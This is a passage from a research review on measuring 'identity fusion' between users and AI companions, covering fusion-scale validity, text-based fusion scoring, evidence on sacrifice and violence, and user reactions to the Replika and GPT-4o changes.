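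Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 Chinese users who were emotionally involved with an AI. Twenty-one spoke of it as having its own consciousness, yet 14 also acknowledged that it was a program running on data. Chen and colleagues call this a "willing suspension of disbelief". The same person might therefore answer a fusion scale differently during a conversation with the AI than at work the next morning.

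A fusion scale for AI should be tested on people who have an AI companion, because imagined relationships are a poor guide to real ones. *Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li et al., 2026) presents a questionnaire on romantic love for AI, developed with 899 Chinese adults. Only 341 said they had ever had a romantic relationship with an AI, and the researchers told the rest to imagine one. In the sample where they compared the two groups, people with experience scored higher on passionate, friendly and selfless love, while people without it scored higher on playful and obsessive love.

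Researchers could ask each question twice, once about how the user feels during a conversation and once about what she believes on reflection. A user whose score drops sharply on reflection may still be fused in some sense, but researchers shouldn't expect her to make sacrifices for the AI between conversations.

### When users already say "fused"

Some companion users use "fusion" in their own sense. In the Substack essay *Fusion is not a title*, vpsubjecth uses the word for a bond with an AI that she feels throughout her body. She and a friend distinguish it from a "merge" and a "tether". She complains that other users treat fusion as a rank, the highest bond a person can reach with an AI.

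People who see fusion as a rank might pick the most extreme picture out of pride. The author, in contrast, could score low on the verbal scale because its wording resembles an idea she dislikes. She rejects the phrase "identity fusion", which she takes to mean that two identities dissolve into "AI soup", and she would presumably also reject "Eli is me". Yet she writes that she and her companion are "fused, but both distinguished", and that they can amplify each other's qualities. This is close to what Swann and colleagues mean by fusion, since they hold that the personal self stays active.

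It helps that the seven statements don't contain the word "fused". Researchers would also need to keep the word out of the survey's advertisements, instructions and title.

### Is a 4 for Eli the same as a 4 for Spain?

Comparing scores across targets requires measurement invariance, which means that people who are equally fused give the same answers whatever the target is. Suppose Nora is exactly as fused with Britain as with Eli. She might still rate her emotional bond with Eli 6 and with Britain 3, because "emotional" is a more natural word for someone she talks to every night. That one statement would raise her average for Eli by 0.43 without any difference in fusion.

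Researchers test invariance in stages. They check first whether the same statements group together for both targets, then whether each statement is tied to the underlying factor about equally strongly, and finally whether equally fused people answer each statement the same way for both targets. The 2011 studies included Spaniards, Americans and immigrants from 22 countries, and found a similar structure in Spanish and English. But everybody answered about a country, so the studies provide little evidence about other kinds of target. In the Spanish surveys of 2024, average fusion was much higher with freedom than with a leader, and differences in how the statements read may explain some of the gap.

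The respondent also has to know which target the question is about. Nora could be thinking of Eli, the model behind it or the company. *Digital Companionship* partly addressed this by letting users choose to have their chatbot's given name appear in the questions. The name points to the persona, but users could still be thinking of the model. Many people also have more than one companion. In one survey, 467 American and British adults who used AI socially averaged 1.67 companions each.

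### What do studies of AI bonds measure instead?

That survey is the most informative use of overlapping circles with AI so far. Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed its data in *Self-Expansion Through AI*. Participants completed the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale by choosing one of seven pictures to show how far they and their AI companion overlapped. Their average score was 3.46.

Sahandi and Banks sorted the participants into five groups by their answers on several measures. The closest group, 6.5% of the sample, averaged 5.69 on the IOS scale. Another 8.3% averaged 1.00, the lowest possible score. Even the closest group neither affirmed nor denied, on average, that the AI could feel (3.94 out of 7). This supports the view that a user can include an AI in her sense of self without being convinced it has a mind. The finding doesn't establish fusion, because the IOS scale measures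 closeness and has no picture of the self immersed in a larger whole.

*When Artificial Intelligence Voices Human Concerns*, a study of AI voices delivering messages about climate change, measured "perceived identity oneness", or how far listeners feel that their identity overlaps with the speaker's. The name sounds even closer to fusion, but this measure also comes from research on closeness. It covers a voice that people hear in a message, not a companion they have known for months.

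Reciprocal strength is harder to find in the existing scales. The closest match is in the Machine Companionship Scale, which Jaime Banks developed from the same survey of 467 people. Seven of its 12 items measure "eudaimonic exchange", a purposeful give-and-take in which both sides elevate each other. The other five measure a sense of bonding and being in step with the AI. Scores for eudaimonic exchange were high in almost every group. The second-least involved group averaged 4.76 out of 7, although its members averaged only 2.28 on the IOS scale. Many of them probably found the AI useful and enriching without feeling that it was part of them.

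The interviews by Chen and colleagues suggest that few users see themselves as strengthening an AI. Four of the 52 interviewees felt responsible for responding to its moods, such as by comforting it. But the interview guide had no section on what users do for the AI, so others might have said more if asked. The team used these interviews to build the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory and tested it on 673 Chinese users. Its 20 items cover emotional realism (the feeling that the AI's affection is real), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. A fused user would probably score high on several of these, but so would someone who was only in love with the AI or afraid of losing it.

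That fear is central to attachment scales. Chen and colleagues describe a 2025 questionnaire by Yang and Oshio, who adapted a standard measure of adult attachment to AI and kept its two dimensions, anxiety and avoidance. Chen and colleagues argue that such a scale may miss what is particular to AI, because attachment theory grew out of bonds with conscious human partners. The same objection applies to fusion scales, which were first used to measure fusion with groups of people.

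Dependence is also distinct from fusion. The final version of the LLM-D12 dependence scale has six items on relying on a language model for decisions and thinking, and six on treating it as a companion or a sentient being. Nora might be unable to write an email without ChatGPT but feel no loyalty to it, or she might be fused with a persona she talks to once a week.

The love questionnaire by Li and colleagues comes closest to measuring willingness to sacrifice. Its 24 items cover six styles of love, including selfless love, or Agape. Fusion researchers normally treat willingness to make sacrifices as a consequence of fusion, so a high Agape score could indicate that a user would make sacrifices without showing whether fusion is the reason. Li and colleagues also warn that some earlier studies borrowed questionnaires and simply replaced "partner" with "AI", which produced items about visiting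 each other's homes. The faults in "I make Eli strong" are less obvious.

### Scoring fusion from text

Questionnaires reach only people who agree to answer them, while companion users produce large amounts of text. In *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) try to estimate fusion from writing, based on the idea that fused people use words for themselves and words for the target almost interchangeably.

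The program first blanks out the words for the target in a text, such as "my country" or "we". A language model that specialises in filling gaps then estimates how likely "I", "me" or "my" would be in each blank. Next the program blanks out the words for the self and estimates how likely the target words would be there. It combines the two results, *a* and *b*, as

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both numbers are high. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.25 but the harmonic mean is 0.16.

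Wright and colleagues chose the formula to reflect the two-way nature of fusion. But being able to swap words in both directions is not the same as believing that the self and the target strengthen each other. The program also estimates how well family words would fit in place of the target, and adds word counts and other machine-learned features of the text.

The team trained and tested CLIFS on 871 short essays by Americans about their country, religion or university. The writers had also answered the verbal scale, although those who wrote about their country had seen only four of its seven statements. On essays not used in training, CLIFS's predictions correlated at .63 with the writers' actual scores and were off by about one point on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

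In a test on 97 essays, the text-based measure sorted writers into low, medium and high fusion more accurately than a research assistant did. But only one assistant took part, so the comparison doesn't show how well people in general can judge fusion from text. The measure was also worse at identifying highly fused writers than moderately fused ones, which is a drawback because highly fused people are the most likely to do something drastic.

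The Violence Risk Index, an older way of scoring text, searches for words from handmade lists, which its developers based on more than 4,000 pages of manifestos. One part is supposed to detect fusion, but when Wright and colleagues ran it on the essays, its scores had almost no correlation with the verbal scale (−.02). The index may still help to identify violent texts, but its fusion score does not appear to measure fusion.

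Wright and colleagues also added their own fusion features to the Violence Risk Index and report that its score on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy rose from .18 to .62, an improvement of more than 240%. Most of the gain came from feeding the index's existing outputs into a better classifier, which alone reached .53. Passages from the same 15 manifestos appeared in both the training and test data, so the program may partly have learned to recognise authors.

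Chat logs would be harder to score than essays. An essay writer mentions "my country", but Nora calls Eli "you", which can also mean people in general. "We" might mean Nora and Eli, or Nora and her sister. The program would need a new list of target words and somebody to check who each pronoun refers to. It would also have to exclude role-play, in which "I" may refer to a character such as a pirate or a vampire.

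Eli's replies would also have to be removed, along with anything Nora asked Eli to write for her. Separating a user's writing from an AI's can be difficult outside the chat window too. In her essay, vpsubjecth credits her AI companion with styling and spellchecking, and the essay ends with a long passage under the companion's name. A program that scored the whole essay would partly be measuring the model's prose.

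Above all, the people whose chats a program learns from would have to complete a fusion questionnaire about their companion. Otherwise, no one could tell whether the program was detecting fusion or just affection. CLIFS can at least run on a researcher's own computer, so intimate conversations would not have to go to an outside company.

### The study that is missing

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the open web in December 2026 found no study that used a fusion scale with an AI as the target, though several come close. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* lists targets that fusion researchers have studied, including religious groups, gun rights, democracy, humanity and climate action, but does not list an AI.

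Research on AI and the self has the opposite gap, because it covers AI but doesn't measure fusion with it. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers and arranges the relationships they describe as pairs of circles, from "Separated" to "Merged". The diagram resembles a fusion scale, but it classifies relationships in the literature and doesn't measure how individual users feel. The review's table of questionnaires in use includes scales for authenticity, autonomy and trust, but none for fusion. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), an account of how AI might contribute to radicalisation, includes both fusion and AI companions in its theory. Fusion in this theory affects how readily a person in an online group adopts the group's violent ideas, but the person isn't fused with the AI.

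Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate government surveillance or social media with GPT-4o. Before the debate, the researchers measured how closely connected participants felt to the topic. They did not measure a bond with the chatbot, which participants had not yet met. Researchers could ask the same question about a chatbot, but three rounds of debate are unlikely to produce fusion with it.

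A proper validation study would start with interviews in which companion users read the statements aloud and explain how they understood each one, especially "I make Eli strong". Researchers would then rewrite or replace any statements that users understood in conflicting ways.

The survey would have to be large. In Sahandi and Banks's data, the closest group made up 6.5% of people who already used AI socially, so finding 200 such users would take a sample of about 3,100 social users. Recruiting from companion forums would be cheaper, but it would bring in many people who share a vocabulary and have reasons to defend their relationships.

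Each participant would answer the fusion statements about the companion, a close friend and their country, in random order. This would allow a test of measurement invariance within the same people. They would also complete the IOS scale and measures of attachment, dependence and love. If the fusion statements formed a single factor with one of those measures, the new scale would add little. If the statements about strength formed a separate factor from those about oneness, a single average would be misleading.

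Some participants should complete the scale again after six months, as the Spanish students did. The researchers would have to record every model change in between, because a lower score might mean either that the scale is unreliable or that a model change made Eli sound different.

A fusion questionnaire also has to predict something that measures of attachment, dependence and selfless love don't. Willingness to pay to keep a companion is a weak test, because an attached user would pay for the comfort and a dependent one for the help. Researchers could instead ask Nora to choose, at first hypothetically, between talking to Eli for another year before the company deletes it and losing access today so that the company preserves it unchanged on a server she can never reach. If she is mainly attached, she should prefer the extra year, whereas fusion should make her more willing to give up contact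 so that Eli can continue to exist. Selfless love might lead her to the same choice, so fusion scores would have to predict it better than Agape scores do.

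## How well does fusion predict defence and sacrifice among people?

Most of the evidence on whether fused people defend a group or make sacrifices for it comes from questionnaires about fighting and dying.

### The fight-and-die scale

Swann, Gómez and colleagues (2009), in *Identity Fusion*, introduced the fight-and-die scale, on which respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, originally from −3 (totally disagree) to 3 (totally agree). The five fighting statements cover willingness to fight someone who physically threatened another Spaniard, fight someone who insulted Spain, help others take revenge for such an insult, accept hurting people to protect the group, and do anything to protect it. The other two cover willingness to give one's life, either to save another member or to win the group status or money.

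Fused people score higher than others on this scale, but their scores are often not high. In the first experiment of the 2009 paper, fused students averaged −1.96 on the fighting statements and −0.67 on the dying statements, while the others averaged −2.38 and −1.26. On average, fused students disagreed with both sets of statements, but less firmly than the others. In a preliminary study for the same paper, fused students averaged 0.93 on fighting, so scores can vary a lot even within one university. When researchers write that fused people are willing to fight and die for a group, they usually mean that fused people are more willing than others.

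Some of the statements would apply easily to Eli. Nora could say whether she would fight someone who insulted it, for example, but Eli has no fellow members whose lives she could save.

### Jumping in front of a trolley

Other studies make people choose in a hypothetical dilemma. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes at the cost of another life. Swann et al. (2010) changed the problem so that the life at stake was the participant's own, and gave Spaniards four versions. The table shows how many chose to die.

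| Choice | Fused with Spain | Not fused |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to save five Spaniards | 75% | 24% |
| Die to save five Europeans, when sacrificing one Spaniard would also save them | 63% | 24% |
| Die to save either five Europeans or five Americans | 88%, all for the Europeans | 10%, all for the Europeans |
| Push aside a Spaniard who is about to jump to kill five terrorists, and jump instead | 63% | 4% |

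Identification with Spain predicted none of these choices. The differences between fused and non-fused people are large, but the first study included only 24 fused participants and the third only 25.

In the last version, the terrorists die whatever the participant does. Swann et al. conclude that fused people want to be personally involved in protecting the group. However, either the participant or another Spaniard also dies, so some participants may have wanted to save the other man.

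The second and third versions suggest that devotion can extend beyond the target of fusion, since few Spaniards are fused with Europe. But in their 2024 revision of the theory, Swann and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that fusion with Spain predicts dying for Spain but not for Europe, which seems inconsistent with its results. This matters for AI because it affects whether we should expect someone fused with one persona to make sacrifices for other personas too.

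### Ninety studies

Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023) combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants in their meta-analysis, *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for the target was .50, so fusion statistically accounted for about a quarter (.50 squared) of the variation in that support. This is a strong relationship for social psychology.

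Individual results differed widely, and chance explained little of the difference. In *What Makes a Group Worth Dying for*, a multinational study by Swann, Buhrmester and colleagues, the correlation between fusion with one's country and willingness to defend it violently ranged from .61 in Poland (37% of the variation) to .32 in China (10%). The 2024 review suggests that people in some cultures may be more comfortable endorsing violence by the state. The only British result in the meta-analysis was .17, or 3% of the variation. A single result is weak evidence about a country, but it is a reason not to assume the average applies to every group of users.

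The meta-analysis by Varmann and colleagues also covered only fusion with human groups and individuals. It left out brands, values and animals, which in some ways are closer to an AI companion. The most relevant results may be those on groups that participants supported without belonging to, such as the Kurds. The correlation was .62 for these groups and .48 for people's own countries. A companion's user doesn't belong to the same group as the companion either, but supporters of the Kurds were already involved in a political conflict.

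The figure of .50 may be too high. Most of the studies measured fusion and its supposed consequences at the same time, and Varmann and colleagues note that longitudinal studies and experiments generally find smaller effects. Correcting for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often, lowered the figure only to .46, but the method is unreliable when results vary this much. The search for studies ended in January 2020, and 85 of the 106 results came from Spain or the United States. Several members of the team had also helped develop fusion theory.

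### Does anything else predict sacrifice as well?

Identification with a group had an average correlation of .37 with the same outcomes, so it explained about 14% of the variation. This supports the claim that fusion is the better predictor, but fusion did better only in published studies and equally well in unpublished ones.

Varmann and colleagues then made a fairer comparison by looking only at the 30 studies that had measured both in the same people. Fusion was again the stronger predictor (.48 versus .37), and this time the gap did not differ significantly between published and unpublished work.

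However, the verbal fusion scale did not significantly outperform Mael and Ashforth's scale, the identification scale that researchers use most often. Mael and Ashforth's scale includes the statement "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult". Nora takes insults to Eli personally, so she would agree with a version of this statement about Eli. Varmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the result, but the data don't show which is right. Mael and Ashforth's scale may come close to measuring fusion, or fusion and identification may predict extreme acts equally well when their scales use equally strong statements.

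In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) compared fusion with two other rival predictors: sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits, and moral convictions, which are views about right and wrong that people see as central to who they are. Across six surveys, 1,272 Americans and Spaniards answered questions about their position on gun control or abortion, including an adapted fight-and-die scale.

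Fusion was the strongest predictor of willingness to fight and die in every survey when the analysis also included sacred values and moral convictions, although it narrowly missed statistical significance in one survey of 113 people. Sacred values and moral convictions each added significantly to the prediction in only one survey. All three together explained only 12% to 28% of the variation in willingness to fight and die.

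These surveys are relevant to AI because fusion predicted willingness to fight and die even when people were fused with a position on abortion rather than a group. Martel and colleagues caution that the fusion scale may simply be a better questionnaire than the other two. The sacred-values statements are about what people would refuse to give up, while the fusion and fight-and-die statements both express active commitment. Nora, for example, might refuse to sell her chats with Eli at any price but still take no risks to protect Eli.

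### Does the fusion scale partly predict itself?

The verbal fusion scale asks people whether they would do more for the group than other members would, and the fight-and-die scale asks whether they would do anything to protect it. Some of the correlation between the scales may therefore come from asking nearly the same question twice.

Overlap can't account for all of the correlation. The pictorial fusion scale contains no statements, yet in the meta-analysis it correlated at .41 with extreme support (17% of the variation), compared with .52 (27%) for the verbal scale. Gomez et al. (2011) also found that the verbal scale predicted better. Some of its advantage could come from the overlapping statement, but a seven-item scale also tends to be more reliable than a single item.

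The 2009 paper gives a reason to keep the statement. Students who chose the fully overlapping circles said they would fight for Spain more than other Spaniards would, while the other students thought their compatriots would fight more. Feeling more committed than other members seems to go with fusion, even when the fusion scale has no item about it. The best safeguard against overlap between the measures is to record what people do as well as what they say they would do.

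### Which sacrifices were real?

Researchers can't ethically test whether someone would die for a group, so most studies measure intentions. For *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, Mason, Winter and colleagues (2022) questioned 65 people demonstrating outside the British Parliament for or against leaving the European Union. Fusion with their own side explained 19% of the variation in their fight-and-die scores. On a scale from 7 to 35, the more strongly fused activists averaged 19 and the non-fused 14, both below the midpoint of 21. These activists had given up time to demonstrate, but the questions were about hypothetical sacrifices.

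The royal funeral study looked more like a test of real generosity. White, Morales and colleagues (2024), in *How shared suffering bonded Britons witnessing the Queen's funeral*, surveyed 1,632 people who had watched Elizabeth II's funeral live. They asked how much of a possible £15 reward each would give to a charity for preserving the monarchy. Participants didn't know that the charity was fictional and that nobody would lose any money.

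The average pledge was £7.36. Each step up the five-picture scale was associated with an extra £1.15 for fusion with the British public and £0.44 for fusion with the people participants had watched with. Fusion with the public explained 7% of the variation in pledges, and fusion with fellow watchers explained 1%. Both figures are far below the 25% that the meta-analysis found, though the charity served the monarchy rather than either group. The results suggest that fusion may predict modest gifts less well than it predicts answers about heroic sacrifice.

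*Anti-social behavior and soccer identities* (Newson, Peitz and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 202 Australian football fans, who were asked whether they had fought or physically abused rival fans, been banned from matches or faced prosecution over football. Among ultras (members of hard-core supporter groups), 20% reported at least one of these, compared with 6% of other fans. The odds roughly doubled with each extra point on the seven-point fusion scale. Identification made almost no difference once the analysis included fusion.

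In the same paper's Indonesian study, 86 fans were asked whether they had ever attacked or injured someone for supporting the opposition. Thirty-seven per cent of ultras and 9% of other fans said they had. Among the ordinary fans, those who were fused were more likely to report past violence, but there were only about six of them, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Ultras reported violence whether or not they were fused. In both countries, belonging to an ultras group was the biggest predictor.

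The football studies come closer than the others to measuring what people do, but they rely on fans' own reports of their past behaviour. Fighting alongside each other may have made fans more fused. Some fans may also have hidden violence to protect their club's reputation, and Newson and colleagues think fused Indonesian fans were especially likely to do so in face-to-face interviews.

*Strongly fused individuals feel viscerally responsible to self‐sacrifice* (Chinchilla, 2022) lists volunteering for armed combat among the acts that fusion predicts willingness to perform. Martel and colleagues cite field research on people who had actually volunteered. In Libya's 2011 civil war, fusion with a battalion was associated with fighting on the front line rather than providing logistical support. Varmann and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which people's fusion with another gender group predicted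 whether they went through with surgery to change sex. Along with the donations after the death of Cecil the lion, these cases show that fusion can predict acts of personal sacrifice, but they are too few and too varied to show how strong the relationship typically is.

### Threat, justification and norms

Swann and colleagues say that strong fusion tends to predict support for violence only when the group faces an imminent threat. This pattern is partly built into the fight-and-die scale, because several of its statements are about protecting the group. Strongly fused people tend to feel positively towards other groups that are familiar and unthreatening.

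The Brexit study shows that threat can make a difference. Fused activists were somewhat more likely than others to say they might use political violence if someone forcibly dismantled their campaign group, but no more likely to say they would use it to achieve the group's aims. If the same holds for AI, Nora might resist Eli's deletion without wanting to do anything drastic to make Eli more popular.

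According to Chinchilla et al. (2021), fusion theory predicts only that fused people will make large personal sacrifices for a group's well-being. Whether they use violence should depend on the group's norms and their own moral beliefs. Swann and colleagues summarise that research as finding that fusion predicted violence only among people convinced that the violence was justified.

Equally devoted people may act differently depending on the norms of the group or individual they are fused with. Swann and colleagues expect fusion with a pacifist group such as the Quakers to have little or even a negative relation to violence, but say that researchers have hardly studied this. Norms may also lead to violence without strong fusion, since many of the violent Indonesian ultras had low fusion scores and may have been following their group's traditions. In Nora's case, norms could come from the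 way Eli talks about conflict or from other users of the app.

*Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* reports that the texts of terrorists and other violent extremists showed signs of fusion along with a sense of existential threat, hostility to another group and norms that condoned violence. Texts by attackers can't show how many people with the same combination never attack anyone. Detecting fusion from wording is also unreliable, as the Violence Risk Index showed.

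### What happens when researchers raise fusion?

Fusion and willingness to sacrifice might be correlated because something else, such as a recent attack, increases both. Experiments can help rule this out. Swann and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which raising people's fusion with a group also raised their stated willingness to fight and die for it. The 2024 experiments, in which researchers told Spaniards that psychologists had understood them, had similar results.

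These results support a causal link, but whatever raised fusion may also have changed other feelings that made people more willing.

Other experiments challenged participants' views of themselves instead of manipulating fusion. In the sixth survey by Martel and colleagues, some participants were told that psychologists disagreed with how they saw themselves. Among them, each extra point of fusion was associated with 0.43 points more willingness to fight and die, compared with 0.14 among people who received no feedback. In three earlier surveys, the team asked people to write about who they were or what they hoped to leave behind, and this made no difference. A threat to the self may therefore make fused people more willing to defend a target even when the target is safe. By analogy, humiliation at work might make Nora more protective of Eli.

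The experiments that come closest to measuring real sacrifice used exercise to raise physical arousal. Swann and colleagues describe research in which high school students rode exercise bikes, sprinted or played dodgeball. Arousal made strongly fused students more likely to support their group, for instance by giving their own money to a member in need. However, the researchers had raised the students' arousal rather than their fusion with the group.

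### A tenfold risk in 100,000 users

Even a strong predictor can be poor at identifying the few people who will do something rare. As an invented example, suppose a companion app has 100,000 users and 5% of them are fused with their companion. In a given year, 10 in every 10,000 fused users do something drastic to defend the companion, compared with 1 in every 10,000 of the rest.

| | Users | Rate of drastic acts | Expected number who act |
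|---|---|---|---|
| Fused | 5,000 | 10 per 10,000 | 5 |
| Not fused | 95,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 14.5 |

Fused users are ten times as likely to act as other users, but about two-thirds of those who act are not fused. If the company treated all 5,000 fused users as dangerous, it would be wrong about 4,995 of them.

A real questionnaire would do worse because it would also misclassify people. If it identified 80% of fused users and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would flag 13,500 people, of whom about five would act.

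Fusion scores would be more useful for predicting common behaviour than rare behaviour. If half of fused users but only a tenth of the others would pay extra to keep a persona, knowing whether a customer was fused would greatly help the company predict whether that customer would pay.

Fusion could also matter for safety even though measuring it identifies few dangerous individuals. If fusion causes the extra risk in the example, and a change to the app prevented it, all 100,000 users would act at the lower rate. The expected number of drastic acts would fall from 14.5 to 10 without anyone identifying the dangerous users.

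## What do users do when their AI companion is changed or withdrawn?

In studies of people, fusion predicts that people will defend the target mainly when something threatens it. The threat to an AI companion usually comes from the company that runs it, which can change a persona's manner overnight or switch it off. Researchers and journalists have followed three such events closely: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023, OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025, and its retirement of the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. None of the studies of these events measured fusion, so they show what users did but not whether fusion was the reason.

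### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Users on Reddit described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

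In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums in the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the rest of February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 to 321, and posts mentioning mental health problems from 4 to 63. They found no such shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a later Replika update, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the results. They also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, of which 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika and 40 to losing it altogether.

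Some posts that the software classed as joyful were jokes mocking the altered Replikas. In others, users shared ways around the filter or declared loyalty to their companions. Mockery seems inconsistent with fusion, unless the user had decided that the altered Replika was no longer her companion.

The same team ran two surveys. In one, 101 people from Replika forums rated their relationships on the IOS scale and reported feeling closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users imagined that various things in their lives no longer existed. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) but less than a pet (75). They expected to be as disappointed by losing their Replika as by losing a favourite app (both 75). People seem to be disappointed when they lose any software they like,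 but to mourn a companion more.

Two experiments tested whether a change in the companion causes this mourning. In the first, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. They rated their expected mourning at an average of 51 out of 100 if the update made their companion cold towards them, compared with 8 if nothing changed. An option to go back to the old version lowered the rating to 39. In the second experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement instead. A companion that could now love more than 600 other users at the same time prompted more mourning (40) than one that had only become better at understanding language (21), although participants thought both were more capable than before. People evidently react to what an update does to the relationship. But both experiments only asked participants how they would feel and how they would value the product after an imagined update,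 and did not observe what they did after a real one.

A later paper by De Freitas's team covers 54,861 Reddit posts and adds ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika update and from 20% to 33% after the ChatGPT one. The earlier paper had put the Replika rise at about 11 percentage points rather than 25, so the size of the rise must depend a good deal on how researchers select and classify posts. Comparing the two products is still useful, because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion and had announced GPT-5 in advance, yet users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas cautions that people who post on Reddit are probably heavier users than most and may have fewer friends offline.

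### GPT-4o, August 2025

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 6–7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours, often under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. The posts came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers coded every post for ten themes. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or partner, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Nearly three-fifths fit none of the themes.

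Lai then used word lists to separate protest in the language of rights and consent from protest in the language of friendship and grief. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% against 15%), but not reliably more likely to use the language of grief. Among the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", about half (only 16 posts) used the language of rights, and Lai treats this result as suggestive.

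In the posts that Lai quotes, users mostly claim rights for themselves. One person claimed a basic right "to be able to pick who I talk to". A few also argued for the model's sake, as might be expected of someone who had fused with GPT-4o. One said "We all want to live" and asked OpenAI to find a place for everyone. Another asked people not to hate GPT-5, because OpenAI's greed wasn't its fault, which is slight evidence that concern for one model can extend to its replacement.

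Many users tied their companion to one model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote about a persona. Lai argues that the posts contain few stories about moving to another service because, if Rui can exist only on GPT-4o, the user's only option is to make OpenAI bring it back. The argument is plausible, but such stories are also rare because of how the posts were selected, since people who had already moved their companion elsewhere had less reason to post under #Keep4o.

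*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, lists transferring the companion to another AI system among the ways people try to preserve the relationship. Fusion theory would predict that people fused with a persona would move it to another system, and that people fused with a particular model would not. But people who simply believe that their companion resides in the persona, or in the model, would behave the same way whether or not they were fused with it.

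### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some paying users wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work off it and preferred its manner. According to the Daily Dot, OpenAI's data showed that only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day by early 2026.

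*OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, and the AI relationships community is heartbroken* (2026) reports that a petition to save the model gathered 20,500 signatures. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) gives ChatGPT's weekly users at the time as about 800 million, so 0.1% would be roughly 800,000 people. Even if every signature came from that group, only about one in forty of them signed.

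IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion* describes users who threatened to cancel their subscriptions, publicly criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wrote to the company. Some of them were in China, where people need special software to reach ChatGPT. One user said goodbye to a persona called Avery and cancelled her subscription. She had tried to continue with a newer model but could not get it to identify itself as Avery.

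OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but said on its help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, that the model would remain available through the API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Users who mainly wanted the model to go on existing had some reason to be relieved, but those who wanted to talk to Avery in the usual app did not. Comparing users' reactions to this news would have been an easy way to test what they cared about.

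### Blaming the company

Protest over companions seems to be part of a longer shift in users' posts, away from affection and towards complaints about platforms' rules. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analysed 3,292 Reddit posts from 2017 to August 2025 by people who described a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. Of these posts, 31% were mainly about technical problems, 26% about the platforms' rules and filters, and only 6% about love and contentment. Each year the odds that a post was about rules and filters rose by 36%, and the odds that it was mainly affectionate fell by 30%.

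Most of these posts came from Replika and Character.AI forums, and users of both services complained about tighter filters, so the trend may not hold for AI romance generally. Chang and colleagues found that people tended to blame opaque company decisions for trouble in the relationship, and that several left a platform without giving up on AI romance.

*What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that many users distinguish the companion from the company that hosts it. They can then believe that the companion still exists but that the company has trapped or censored it, and some get stuck trying to restore the old personality. This matters for fusion theory because a user can defend her companion only if she believes that it still exists and that someone else is harming it, not that it has simply become unkind.

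### What did it cost them?

The cheapest acts of defence were far more common in these sources than the expensive ones.

| What users did | What they gave up | What they could hope to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Posted, emailed or signed a petition | Minutes, and perhaps some embarrassment | The old companion back |
| Cancelled a subscription | Access to the newer models | The monthly fee, and pressure on the company |
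| Paid to regain access | The fee, and the work needed to earn it | The old companion back |
| Rebuilt the persona on another model or service | Hours of copying and correcting | Something close to the old companion |
| Tried to free the chatbot from its maker | $900 in one case | The chatbot's freedom |

Cancelling may benefit a user even though it looks like a sacrifice. If she kept paying only because of GPT-4o, she loses little by cancelling once the model is withdrawn, and she saves money.

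The examples of paying and rebuilding come mostly from *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), which studied 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of the same name with more than 27,000 members. Software grouped the posts by topic. About 250 dealt with model updates and loss, and just over a fifth of those were about ways to preserve a companion. Users kept logs of important conversations, wrote instructions that described the companion's style, and retold it old stories. One user wrote that every retelling "strengthens intimacy".

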